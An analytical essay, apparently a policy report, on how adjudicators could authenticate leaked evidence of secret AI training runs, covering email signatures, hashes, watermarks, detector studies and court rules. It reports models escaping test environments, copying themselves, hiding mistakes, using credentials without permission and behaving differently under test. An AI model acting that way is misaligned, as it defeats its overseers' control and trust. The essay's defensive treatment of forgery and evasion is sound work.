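A genuine transcript may be just as misleading. If a user told the model to play a villain in a thriller, its threats can look real once somebody deletes that instruction. The user may also have asked the same question a thousand times and kept the one alarming answer, or the transcript may come from another company's model.

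The transcript may also have little to do with the charge. In the invented case, the limit applies to the size of the training run, and a model that stayed below it could still misbehave. Even a transcript containing the statement that the model's makers trained it in secret would be weak evidence, because models often produce false statements about themselves, sometimes including the wrong company as their maker.

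The obvious response is for examiners to run the model again, which requires the exact version, the full instructions it received, any tools it could use and the settings that control how it picks words. Models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

Failure to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence that the transcript is false. If the model tries to copy itself in one run out of 1,000, examiners who run it 500 times have a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it do so. They would need about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The model may also behave differently if the repeat looks like a test, and some of the original conditions, such as a live connection to another company's server, may be impossible or unsafe to recreate.

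If the behaviour does recur, examiners learn that the model is capable of it. This matters for safety, but it does not show that the events in the transcript took place. A word-for-word match is stronger evidence. If the random element is fixed, the same model given the same input may produce the same text, although small hardware differences can change the result. If several hundred words matched exactly, examiners could be almost sure that this model or a close copy had written them. They would still not know when or for whom, because an accuser with a stolen copy could have produced the transcript recently.

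The laboratory could also cheat by handing over an older version of the model, or one it had retrained to remove the behaviour. Examiners who find nothing have cleared only the model they received, and they need another way to know whether it is the right one.

A transcript is much more useful when it describes effects outside the laboratory. In the invented case, the model supposedly copied itself out of the network. If the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) stored at two bytes each, the copy is two terabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. The laboratory's internet provider and the owner of the receiving computer might both have records of such a transfer. If neither does, the accuser must explain how the copy got out. However, an attempt that failed inside the network would leave no outside trace,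 so a forger could choose to describe one instead.

### Why a state might forge a breach

A state that has already begun a forbidden training run could forge evidence that its rival started first and present its own breach as self-defence. This is perhaps the most dangerous motive for forgery, because the evidence has to convince only the accuser's own public and a few allies, and only until the race is under way.

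A rival state might also fake a breach to spy on a laboratory. To defend itself, the laboratory might publish the real training log that the accuser's spies had failed to steal, or let in inspectors from rival countries. The accuser could benefit too from the delay while the evidence is checked. The World Court took more than two years to remove Qatar's documents from its case, and a laboratory could lose its lead during a much shorter freeze on chip sales. A third state that wants the agreement to fail might forge evidence against either side.

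A state hiding a real breach may have a reason to forge evidence against itself. If it fears that an employee will leak the breach, it could anonymously release a clumsy fake on the same subject and let journalists debunk it. When the real documents appeared, many people would assume they were another hoax. Macron's campaign achieved something similar on a small scale when its decoys helped staff dismiss real emails.

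Some accusers would be sincere. The CIA did not forge the Niger letters, and a state might buy a false training log from a dealer and believe it. An employee convinced that a breach had happened might also forge a document to prove it, and the claim could still be true.

Motive is poor evidence of forgery. A state with an authentic log of its rival's breach would have many of the same reasons to publish it as a forger would, and would probably use the same intelligence service. Motives are more useful for deciding what to check and what to share. If the accuser would gain most from seeing the laboratory's logs, the adjudicator has a good reason not to pass them on.

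### Real incidents that make false ones believable

In 2023, an AI system escaping its makers' control still sounded like science fiction to many people. By the end of July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had breached systems during testing, according to International Business Times' *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). In September, Forlini's *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) described several scandals at the leading laboratories within a week. A week later, OpenAI introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting worrying behaviour. Its models had hidden mistakes and used login credentials without permission, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026).

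A forger can now copy the style and plot of a real disclosure, and readers will start from a higher estimate of how likely the story is. Suppose a transcript is three times as likely to appear when an incident has happened as when it hasn't. A reader who thought the incident had a 1 per cent chance of having happened should raise that to about 3 per cent after seeing the transcript, while a reader who started at 20 per cent, because similar incidents keep happening, should raise it to about 43 per cent on the same evidence.

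It is reasonable to give such incidents a higher probability than in 2023, but only relevant incidents should count as evidence. The companies' disclosures show that models sometimes break into systems or hide their mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that a particular laboratory hid a training run from inspectors, which would require its managers to decide to hide it and many staff to stay silent. A forger benefits from combining the two kinds of claim, as in the invented case, where a familiar story about a model copying itself makes an unfamiliar one about a secret run more believable.

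Anonymous insiders are also more believable than they used to be. In November 2026, at least 24 sources told the American news site Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models, and some said executives were out of touch with the risks, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). One more unnamed employee with a similar story would hardly stand out. Axios's sources deserve more weight than a single stranger because there were many of them, although some may have been repeating the same few incidents.

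People may doubt a company even when it accuses itself. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, reported in July that flaws were emerging in OpenAI's account of how its models had escaped and hacked another company. There is some reason for suspicion, since a story about a dangerously clever model can also serve as advertising. An adjudicator should therefore treat a company's admission as strong evidence that still needs checking. Here, the hacked company can compare the account with its own records.

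OpenAI's reporting process could eventually help to expose forgeries, because investigators could compare a leaked incident report with genuine ones. But if a leaked incident is missing from the public record, investigators cannot tell from that alone whether the company hid it or someone made it up.

Even the 4chan author's claim about encryption would sound less far-fetched today. Besides the AES result, Anthropic's model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither finding currently affects any system in use, but a forger could still cite the announcement as background for a much bigger claim. However, the HAWK attack came with working code, and Green notes that anyone can check such an attack by running it. The code took a few hours to run against a weakened version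 of HAWK that its designers had published as a challenge. A leaker could offer a similar test by decrypting a message that a stranger had chosen, but this would require access to a system that could break AES-192, and even a real letter would not provide that access.

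## Forensic tests and what each can prove

The 4chan letter was only a picture, so readers had little to judge except its words. Original files give examiners more evidence, because mail servers, editing software and AI tools can leave marks in them. Most tests for these marks give much stronger evidence in one direction than the other. For example, a valid signature on an email is strong evidence that nobody has altered the message, but a missing one is hardly evidence of anything.

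### How a mail server signs an email

DKIM, short for DomainKeys Identified Mail, helps mail servers recognise spam and messages with a false sender. Its designers did not intend it for authenticating old leaks. Crocker (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, sets out the procedure:

1. An organisation with its own mail domain, such as example.com, creates a pair of keys. Its server keeps the private key, which makes signatures. The organisation publishes the public key, which checks them, in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.
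2. When somebody sends an email, the server calculates a hash of the body, including any attachments.
3. The server signs that hash together with some of the header lines. These must include the sender's address. The standard strongly recommends the subject and date but does not require them.
4. The server adds the signature to the header, along with the domain's name and a label, called a selector, that identifies the key.
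5. The receiving server uses the domain and selector to find the public key, recalculates the hash and checks the signature.

Anyone who obtains the email can check the server's signature, even years later, if the public key is still available. They need the original message file, because a screenshot or printout does not preserve the exact text that the server signed.

### What a valid signature proves

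A valid signature on an email shows that someone with the domain's private key signed it and that the signed parts have not changed since. If a hacker changed a computing figure in a stolen email, the hash would no longer match.

DKIM signatures also make genuine emails harder to disown, so checking them is one of the few tests that can reduce the liar's dividend. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019) describes how outsiders used signatures from Google's mail server to authenticate emails stolen from American Democrats in 2016. In some cases the results contradicted party officials who had disavowed the emails.

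A server's signature on an email shows which domain signed it, not who wrote it. If a hacker logs in to an engineer's account and sends a confession, the server will sign it. An administrator with access to the private key can sign anything, including a message with a false date. A signature is therefore stronger evidence when the email harms the organisation that signed it. A laboratory would struggle to disown an incriminating email signed by its own server, but it could have written and signed a helpful one after the accusation.

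Examiners can also misread a valid signature. The standard does not require the signing domain to match the sender address that readers see, so a message supposedly from a laboratory's director could carry a valid signature from an unrelated domain. A server may also sign only the first part of the body so that mailing lists can add a footer without invalidating the signature, but anyone else can then add text below the signed part too. Specter and colleagues think partial signing is fairly rare, and an examiner can detect it by looking for a length limit in the signature.

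A failed DKIM signature is weak evidence of tampering. A mailing list that adds a footer can break a signature, as can a virus scanner that removes an attachment. Crocker says receiving servers should treat an email whose only signature has failed as if it had never been signed. Emails between colleagues may have no signature at all, since a server only needs to sign messages that leave the organisation, and workplace chat does not use DKIM. Much of the evidence about a secret training run would probably be in these internal emails and chats.

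Most of a large email collection can be impossible to verify. The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) describes an examination of a hard drive that supposedly held data from the laptop of Hunter Biden, the US president's son. Two experts verified nearly 22,000 of its almost 129,000 emails, or about 17 per cent. They found no clear evidence of tampering, but could not reach a conclusion about most of the drive's contents because the way people had handled it had damaged files they needed. The newspaper also looked for outside confirmation, such as Swedish government records about an office that Biden rented.

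Verifying 17 per cent of the emails did not authenticate the rest. According to Lawfare, communist intelligence services routinely exploited the mistake of assuming otherwise during the Cold War by mixing forgeries with genuine documents in leaks to Western journalists.

### Old, weak and published keys

Organisations replace their DKIM keys from time to time and usually remove the old public key from the DNS soon afterwards. An examiner may then have a genuine signature but no key to check it with. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes one remedy, an archive of about a million public keys. The project collected most of them by trying common selectors on a million popular domains. Each key's timestamp proves only when the archive stored the key, so users still have to trust that the project's server copied the key correctly.

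The project can also recover some lost keys from old emails. Nearly all DKIM keys use RSA, in which the public key consists of a very large number *n* and a smaller number *e*. If *h* is the number the server signed and *s* is the signature, then *s*ᵉ − *h* is a multiple of *n*. Two emails signed with the same key give two multiples of *n*, and their greatest common divisor is *n* or *n* times a small number that is easy to remove.

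Checking signatures against a public key recovered from emails works only if those emails are genuine. A forger could create a key pair and sign two fake emails. The calculation would then recover the forger's public key, which would validate both fakes. The examiner therefore needs emails from the same domain and period, obtained from someone other than the leaker.

Anyone who obtains a private key can sign new messages in the domain's name. An attacker could copy the key from the server or, if the key is short, calculate it from the public one. *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*, from SIDN, which runs the Netherlands' .nl domain, describes an attack on a short key. Software developer Andreas Wulf found 476,617 DKIM keys on popular domains, 1,726 of them below the minimum length. He cracked one in less than four days and used it to sign fake emails. The German technology news site heise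 reports in *Emails* that the rented server cost about eight euros and that three providers, including Yahoo, delivered a fake. Fewer than one key in 250 was this weak, but an examiner should check the key's length before relying on a signature.

Specter and colleagues want old DKIM signatures to stop proving that emails are real, because blackmailers can use them to authenticate stolen emails. They propose a replacement for DKIM in which, after a short delay, servers publish the information needed to forge a signature. Signatures would still stop spam, but anyone could fake one on an old email. Replacing DKIM keys very often and publishing the old ones would have a similar effect, but the researchers consider this impractical because administrators change keys by hand and a mistake can stop an organisation's email.

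Publishing old private signing keys would deprive adjudicators of one of the best tests for altered email, although the privacy concern behind the idea is reasonable. Once a provider published a key, a signature made with it would be useful only if someone could prove that the signed email existed before the key was published.

A planned successor, DKIM2, would preserve more evidence. Under the November 2026 draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), every server that forwards a message adds its own signature and records any changes it made. A recipient can then undo the changes and check the original signature, so a mailing list's footer no longer destroys the evidence. However, DKIM2 covers only the journey to the recipient's mailbox, and a leaker or hacker usually takes the email from there.

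### Metadata

Examiners have to rely more on metadata when emails are unsigned. Bloomberg News (2025) used both signatures and metadata to examine thousands of emails to and from Jeffrey Epstein. It strongly authenticated some and found no meaningful evidence of fakery, but it found that some emails had been deleted. Signatures could not have revealed those deletions, because each one covers only its own message.

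Many of the older Epstein emails that Bloomberg reported on could not pass a cryptographic test because such tests were not yet common when people sent them. The reporters, quoted in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025), instead searched the headers for verification methods that did not exist at the time, and found none. They also spot-checked the header formats, which matched each mail provider's practice in that period. They argued that so many consistent emails spanning two decades would be difficult to fake.

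That is a good argument that nobody invented the whole collection, but a much weaker one that nobody altered a few emails, because a forger can change a sentence in an unsigned email without changing the header.

Examiners should check metadata for impossible details, like those in Qatar's seals, though converting a file can also create them without any forgery. Missing metadata is ambiguous too, because a careful whistleblower may remove it to avoid being identified.

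The edit history on a cloud storage company's servers is harder to fake, although the customer may be able to delete it.

### Hashes and trusted timestamps

Examiners can use a common method called SHA-256 to turn a file of any type or size into a number with 256 binary digits, called a hash. Changing one character in a training log produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

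If a leaked log has the same hash as a copy held elsewhere, the two files are the same. A mismatch shows only that they differ. Someone may have changed the amount of computing recorded in the log, or just opened the file and saved it again, so the examiner still has to compare the contents. The hashes also do not show which copy came first.

A trusted timestamp can prove that a file existed by a certain time. The owner sends only the file's hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check it against the signed record. The file may still be much older than the timestamp, and it may not be genuine, because a forger can timestamp a fake log in the same way.

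A company could also timestamp two logs, one showing a permitted run and one showing a forbidden run, and later produce whichever suited it. An ordinary timestamping service would not detect this. To prevent it, each company would have to submit its log hashes to a register that accepts only one entry per site per day.

### Content credentials and watermarks

Content Credentials are signed records that cameras, editing software and AI tools can attach to a file to show how it was made and edited. They follow a standard from the industry group C2PA. If the signature is valid, the record has not changed since the tool signed it. A credential from an AI image generator is therefore good evidence that the picture came from that generator.

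A credential from a camera is good evidence that the camera took the picture, but the camera may have photographed a forged memo. Missing credentials prove very little, because many tools never add them and screenshots do not preserve them.

Watermarks often survive better because they are part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID makes changes to an image that people cannot see but Google's software can recognise. According to Indicator, Alexios Mantzarlis's newsletter on digital deception, OpenAI has added SynthID to its tools and launched a website that checks whether an image came from them. The voice company ElevenLabs is also adopting SynthID. A check like the one that exposed the delivery-app hoaxer's badge should therefore catch images from more tools.

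An image without a watermark may still be AI-made. Indicator notes that some websites claim to remove SynthID watermarks, and OpenAI acknowledged that "no single provenance technique is enough on its own".

An AI tool's watermark does not prove that a document is false, because someone may have used the tool to edit a genuine one. A guilty laboratory could run a genuine leaked memo through an AI image editor, circulate the new copy, and then present the watermark as evidence of forgery. Examiners should therefore test the earliest copy they can get, preferably from the person who first received it.

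An AI tool can also watermark text by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that its maker can recognise. The pattern is hard to detect in a short message, and rewording weakens it. If somebody copies the words out of an image, the copied text does not carry the image's watermark.

### Testing AI image detectors on documents

AI image detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave, so they do not need a watermark. Researchers have mostly tested them on pictures of people, animals and scenery. In September 2026, the AIGDoc study tested them on documents.

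For *Beyond Natural Images* (2026), Fu, Yan and colleagues collected 545 photographs of documents, such as receipts, tickets and book pages, and 545 of natural scenes. They used the same AI models to generate a counterpart of each picture, then tested six detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it correctly passed 95 per cent of the real images.

| Detector | Generated natural scenes caught | Generated documents caught |
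|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.66% | 59.41% |
| B-Free | 65.30% | 51.49% |
| MIRROR | 56.18% | 49.37% |
| OmniAID | 38.00% | 29.45% |
| DRCT | 14.37% | 18.96% |
| Effort | 2.90% | 5.30% |

The four best detectors all did worse on documents. The other two did slightly better on them but were poor at both tasks. A program that flagged 5 per cent of all images at random would have done about as well.

Documents seem harder to check because much of a page is blank, and a blank area contains few traces of how it was made. Detectors often examine only the centre of an image. When the researchers tested 25 areas of each picture, the results varied more across documents than across natural scenes. B-Free caught about 43 per cent of generated documents from areas with no text and 53 per cent from areas with a medium amount.

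An examiner could test the whole page, but this would create more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine areas and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 25 areas on 72 per cent of genuine pages. Neighbouring areas are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but the examiner would still need a stricter threshold.

The amount of AI editing also affects detection. With one image generator, DDA caught 58 per cent of documents when the AI redrew most of the picture but only 23 per cent when it made the lightest changes. The test may therefore be less useful for investigating a tainted leak, where the forger may want to change only one figure on a page.

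Fu and colleagues found that training detectors on documents partly closed the gap, so newer detectors may do better. But the study's results came from known AI models and photographs that nobody had tried to disguise, and a forger can choose a different model or disguise the result.

### How far a result should change an estimate

Suppose an inspectorate receives 1,000 photographs of documents, of which 300 are AI-generated forgeries and 700 are genuine. If DDA performs as it did in the study, it will flag about 178 of the forgeries and 35 of the genuine documents.

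| | Forged | Genuine | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 178 | 35 | About 84% |
| Not flagged | 122 | 665 | About 15% |

A flag therefore raises the chance of forgery from 30 per cent to about 84 per cent, which would justify a thorough investigation. A clean result lowers it from 30 per cent to about 15 per cent, which is still far too high for an adjudicator to treat the document as authentic.

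The value of a flag also depends on how common forgery is. If only 2 per cent of the documents were forged, a flagged document would have a 20 per cent chance of being forged. An adjudicator who rejected every flagged document would then be rejecting genuine evidence four times in five.

These figures hold only if forgers do not test their work. A skilled forger can run a fake through the available detectors and revise it until it passes. If DDA caught only one in ten of this forger's images, a clean result would lower the chance of forgery from 30 per cent to 29. An inspectorate could keep its detector secret to prevent this, but the accused party would then find it hard to challenge the results.

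A forger can also evade detection by typing a false memo, printing it and photographing the page. The image is a real photograph, so even a perfect detector would pass it.

Image tests can prove even less about plain digital text. A training log or exported chat has no camera noise or brushwork to examine, and the letters look the same whether an engineer or a forger typed them. Fu and colleagues excluded screenshots and documents created on a computer, so their error rates do not apply to much of the material that would leak from a laboratory.

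Detectors of AI-written text look for patterns in word choice and sentence structure. In a comment on accusations that winners of a short-story prize had used AI, Indicator warns that relying on these detectors is "dicey". In a breach case, even a correct result cannot settle whether a memo is forged, because engineers use chatbots to draft real memos and forgers can write fake ones by hand. Suppose AI helped write half of a laboratory's genuine memos and 80 per cent of forged ones. If a memo had a 30 per cent chance of being forged, a positive result from a detector that never made mistakes would raise that chance to only about 41 per cent.

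### Why forged identity documents are a special case

Experts can still find serious faults in some AI-made documents. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026) examined the output of publicly available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's Nano Banana, and found that they could imitate the general appearance of identity documents but not the details a forensic expert would check.

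Real identity cards are hard to imitate because manufacturers use special materials, inks and printing methods. For example, an ink that glitters under ordinary light has a texture that a generated image may not reproduce. Vinogradov relied on expert judgement of selected examples and did not measure error rates, so the study does not show how often a forgery would pass a real check.

Automated checks can be much less reliable than an expert. In July 2026, Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra reported in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* that even the strongest publicly available models they tested wrongly accepted more than a quarter of synthetic identity cards under settings meant for security. A card that fools software can still look wrong to somebody who knows how the real one is printed.

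Das and colleagues also describe a website called OnlyFake, which sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them. Vinogradov suspects that the site relied mainly on templates of real documents and used AI only for parts such as the portrait. A forger who combines a real template with AI may therefore do better than one who uses only an image generator.

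Flaws in a forged passport can expose it, but this is little help in a dispute over a secret training run. A false whistleblower might need an employee badge, but most badges have fewer security features than a passport, and internal memos usually have none.

### Training records lodged before a dispute

A laboratory can make an altered log much easier to expose by giving someone else a record of the original beforehand. For example, it could hash its training logs each night and send the hash to an inspectorate and a university in another country. Each hash would also cover the previous one, so if someone changed an old log, the hashes recalculated from that night onward would not match the copies already sent.

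If someone later leaks an altered version, the adjudicator can recalculate the hash of the laboratory's original to confirm that the original existed before the leak. David Satter had no such proof of when he wrote his original report.

If the laboratory does not want to reveal the whole log, it can hash each line separately, hash the results in pairs and repeat until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the laboratory needs to lodge only the final hash. To prove that a line belongs to a log of a million lines, it reveals that line and about 20 hashes. This partly solves the problem of blacked-out evidence, because the adjudicator can choose a few surrounding lines and check that they belong to the same log.

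The laboratory should add a secret random number to each line before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders who know the wording of a line but not the percentage in it could hash the line with every possible percentage and see which result matches.

The laboratory could also deposit a hash of each model it trains. If examiners later reran the model to test a leaked transcript, they could use the hash to confirm that the laboratory had not given them a retrained version.

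A lodged hash does not prove that a log is true. A laboratory could record false figures from the start and lodge a valid hash of them. It could also leave a forbidden run out of the logs it hashes. If somebody leaked the real log of that run, it would not match any lodged hash. A forged log would not match either, so the adjudicator could not dismiss a leak just because it has no matching hash.

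Inspectors can test whether a training record is true by repeating part of the training. The laboratory submits hashes of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during a run. The inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints and train the earlier one on the recorded data. If the record is true, the result should be very close to the later checkpoint. Small hardware differences may prevent an exact match, so the inspectors would have to decide how much difference to allow.

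Inspectors could detect widespread falsification by repeating only part of the run. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, checking 59 at random would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For a run with 1,000 intervals, this would take about 6 per cent of the original computing. But if only one interval were false, the same check would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it.

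Independent measurements would make a log harder to fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study, proposes security features inside AI chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. In principle, inspectors could compare a laboratory's log with what the devices recorded. Many of these tools do not exist yet or still need rigorous testing.

To check that the logs are complete, inspectors need to know how many chips the laboratory has. If a site has 500,000 chips and the logs account for only 300,000 in the spring, the laboratory has to explain what the other 200,000 were doing. Some may have been idle or under repair, which maintenance and electricity records could help confirm. But if the laboratory had trained the model at a site it never declared, the inspectors would have no logs or chip count to compare, and might again depend on a leak to learn of the site.

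## Procedures that protect a breach finding

No AI agreement contains rules for judging a leak, so an adjudicator would have to borrow them from courts, human-rights investigators and arms inspectors.

### Eight steps from receipt to finding

| Step | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the file | Someone changes its dates or metadata by opening it | A few hours and a secure computer |
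| Record custody | Nobody can later rule out tampering after the file arrived | Little time, but the record could identify the source |
| Demand originals | Experts on each side test different copies, or only a screenshot | Weeks or months, and possible exposure of trade secrets |
| Question the source in confidence | The adjudicator trusts an insider who does not exist or did not see the events | Days or weeks, and some danger to the source at every contact |
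| Let the accused answer | A plain mistake or missing context goes unnoticed | Weeks, in which the accused may look for the source or destroy records |
| Appoint neutral experts | The adjudicator has to choose between two sides' paid experts | Fees, arguments over names, and more people who know the secrets |
| Seek records the source could not have made | Several forgeries from one office seem to confirm one another | Months, and the cooperation of outsiders |
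| State the finding's confidence | Governments repeat "probably authentic" as proof of a breach | Little time, but allies who want action may object |

The recipient should copy the file on a computer with no internet connection, hash it, lock away the original and work only on copies. FindLaw, a legal information site, similarly advises lawyers who suspect a deepfake to record where the file came from, keep the native file and the device, and look for gaps in custody. The custody record can refer to the source by a code, while one official keeps the name elsewhere.

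The adjudicator should also order the accused to keep its records. This does little harm to an innocent company. A broad order, such as one covering every training record from the spring, does not reveal which document leaked.

Checking a document can expose the person who supplied it. In 2017 the American intelligence contractor Reality Winner sent a classified report to The Intercept, a news website, which showed the government a copy to check whether it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed the report. Six people had printed it, and one of them, Winner, had emailed the website from her work computer. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

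A laboratory can give each employee a slightly different version of a memo, so that a leaked copy identifies the leaker. The adjudicator could protect the source by showing the laboratory a retyped text, but retyping removes layout and metadata that an innocent laboratory might need to prove forgery. A reasonable compromise is to let neutral experts examine the file while the laboratory sees only the retyped text and sends them questions.

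The interviewer should ask the source for details that a coached witness may not have prepared, such as who usually spoke first at a weekly meeting. The interviewer should also separate what the source saw from what colleagues said. A source who won't tell the adjudicator their name might tell a lawyer, who could confirm the source's job without revealing the name. If that is too dangerous, the document can still serve as a lead.

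The accused company should first answer general questions without seeing the leak, as Iraq did when the IAEA asked about Niger. It should then have to say which lines are false, what the original contained and where the supposed author was that day. Investigators can check a specific denial, and one that proves false counts against the company.

Courts have long sent neutral experts to check disputed accounts. After mines damaged two British warships off Albania in 1946, the International Court of Justice, hearing the Corfu Channel case, sent naval officers from other countries to the coast. They reported that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. Few people who understand large training runs are independent of the companies that do them, so a panel on an AI breach might need one expert from each side and a third whom both accept.

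When the adjudicator seeks outside records, it should ask the electricity company or messaging provider directly, not through the accuser. It should request records covering a longer period than it needs, so that the provider can't easily tell which side an answer would help. A memo repeated by three allied services does not count as an outside record.

A breach finding combines several judgements, so it can be much less certain than any one of them. Suppose an adjudicator is 75 per cent sure that a log is authentic, 75 per cent sure that it is accurate if authentic, and 75 per cent sure that the events it records, if accurate, would breach the agreement. The chance that the log shows a real breach is then only 42 per cent. A published finding should therefore give the three judgements separately.

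### The Berkeley Protocol and stolen documents at tribunals

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, helps investigators use online material as evidence of war crimes and other abuses. It tells them to save a full copy of the page, its web address and source code, the time of collection and a hash. It then tells them to examine the material's source, the file's technical features and its content.

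These rules would suit a leak posted on a message board, where the page may vanish within hours. If someone had followed them on the night of the Macron Leaks, the time of the first upload might still be known. But the protocol covers information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request, so it is much less useful for a training log that an engineer hands over privately. Investigators also cannot use it to compel a company to produce an original.

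International tribunals rarely reject evidence just because someone obtained it illegally. In the Corfu Channel case the judges used evidence from a British minesweeping operation even though they ruled that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty. Later tribunals have differed over hacked and leaked documents:

- In *Caratube v. Kazakhstan*, an investment tribunal decided in 2015 to admit documents that hackers had taken from the Kazakh government and posted online. It excluded confidential exchanges with lawyers.
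- In *ConocoPhillips v. Venezuela*, most of the arbitrators held in 2014 that they had no power to reopen an earlier decision because of American diplomatic cables on WikiLeaks. One of them, Georges Abi-Saab, dissented.
- The Special Tribunal for Lebanon refused in 2015 to admit cables from WikiLeaks because the defence had not shown that they were authentic.

The Lebanon tribunal's approach suits a breach dispute best because it tests whether a document is reliable, regardless of how well known it is. Admitting stolen files rewards theft, but an adjudicator that excluded them all might never learn about a secret training run. The adjudicator could reduce this harm by requiring any state that submits stolen files to explain how it got them and hand over the whole collection. Neutral experts could then check for tampering, such as leaving out a refusal or deleting the word "exercise".

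### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what guilty parties gain by calling genuine evidence fake. Tesla tried something similar in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Its lawyers would not confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded statements about the car's driving software, and argued that famous people are often deepfaked. The judge rejected the argument. According to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, American defence lawyers have begun to use a "deepfake defense".

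*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest experiments on the subject, five studies of political scandals with more than 15,000 American adults. Some people saw only a report of a scandal, and others also saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The false dismissal raised support for the politician when the report was in text but had little effect when there was a video. Evidence of an AI breach would mostly be text, so a false dismissal might work there too. But the experiments measured voters' support, and an adjudicator with weeks to check a memo should be harder to sway.

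People can also become doubtful without believing a particular lie. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. About one in six of those who saw a deceptive clip believed it, and over a third were unsure. Among those who saw the full video, which revealed the trick, just over a quarter were unsure. The uncertain viewers also trusted news on social media less. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that general warnings did not help people identify fakes and made them more likely to dismiss real videos. An adjudicator that begins every case with a general warning about forgery could therefore help a guilty party by making people more likely to dismiss real evidence.

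Legal training does not seem to help people recognise AI-generated fakes. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, tried to tell whether 28 items were authentic or AI-generated and did slightly worse than chance overall.

| Type of item | Accuracy | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
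| Images and audio | About chance | Accepting fakes |
| Video and text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items |

People were most confident about the type of item they judged least accurately. The result for text is the most worrying for a breach case, because people already mistake genuine text for fake, and a company could exploit that by calling a genuine memo fake. Participants in the study only had to classify items, though, while an adjudicator can also question witnesses and compare records.

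American courts have mostly responded to unsupported claims of fakery by demanding evidence. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes one such case, *State v. Amyda*. A woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept, and she recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the man's hand. Police never found the recording device or established the file's digital history, and the defence pointed to well-known deepfakes. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction because nothing suggested that anyone had manipulated this video.

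A genuine leak may also lack any digital history, and other evidence can make up for that, as it did in the Iowa case. But the woman in that case personally knew the room and the man. A leaked memo has no equally strong link to its setting unless a colleague remembers receiving it.

### The proposed American rule 901(c)

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar. A party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is, and one knowledgeable witness is often sufficient. Rule 901(c) would raise the bar for suspected AI fabrications. In a draft that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discussed in May, the process has two steps:

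1. The party that objects must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" by generative AI.
2. If it does, the court admits the item only if the party offering it shows that it is "more likely than not authentic".

The objecting party would normally have to give notice before trial. According to the committee's explanatory note, a witness's testimony will not usually be enough at the second step, since the witness may also have been fooled. Judges could limit the liar's dividend by excluding general demonstrations of how easy forgery is. The note cites a case in which a court excluded a demonstration of how to fake a text message because nothing connected it to the messages in dispute.

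The latest version dates from 15 September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that it keeps both steps and leaves the jury free to reject an item that the judge admits. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has also proposed listing eight signs that could support an objection:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression marks
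- no native file, only a copy
- gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in sound or synchronisation
- known use of generative AI by the party offering the item
- independent evidence that contradicts it

The list would work badly for leaks, though it makes sense for a phone video in a divorce case. A careful whistleblower removes metadata, photographs a screen instead of taking the native file, and keeps no custody record. A guilty laboratory could point to all three signs and pass the first step every time. An adjudicator in a breach case should give much more weight to the last sign on the list, a contradiction with independent evidence.

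The draft would also fail to cover some of the most effective forgeries, because it applies only to fabrication by generative AI. If someone changed a computing figure by hand, the way someone altered David Satter's report, the ordinary low standard would apply. An adjudicator needs one rule that covers every kind of alteration, and that rule should require much stronger proof for sanctions than for an inspection.

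The committee has not approved the rule, and its members do not agree that they need one yet. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January. Of the 931 who replied, only 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. That figure leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to someone's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the charges without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

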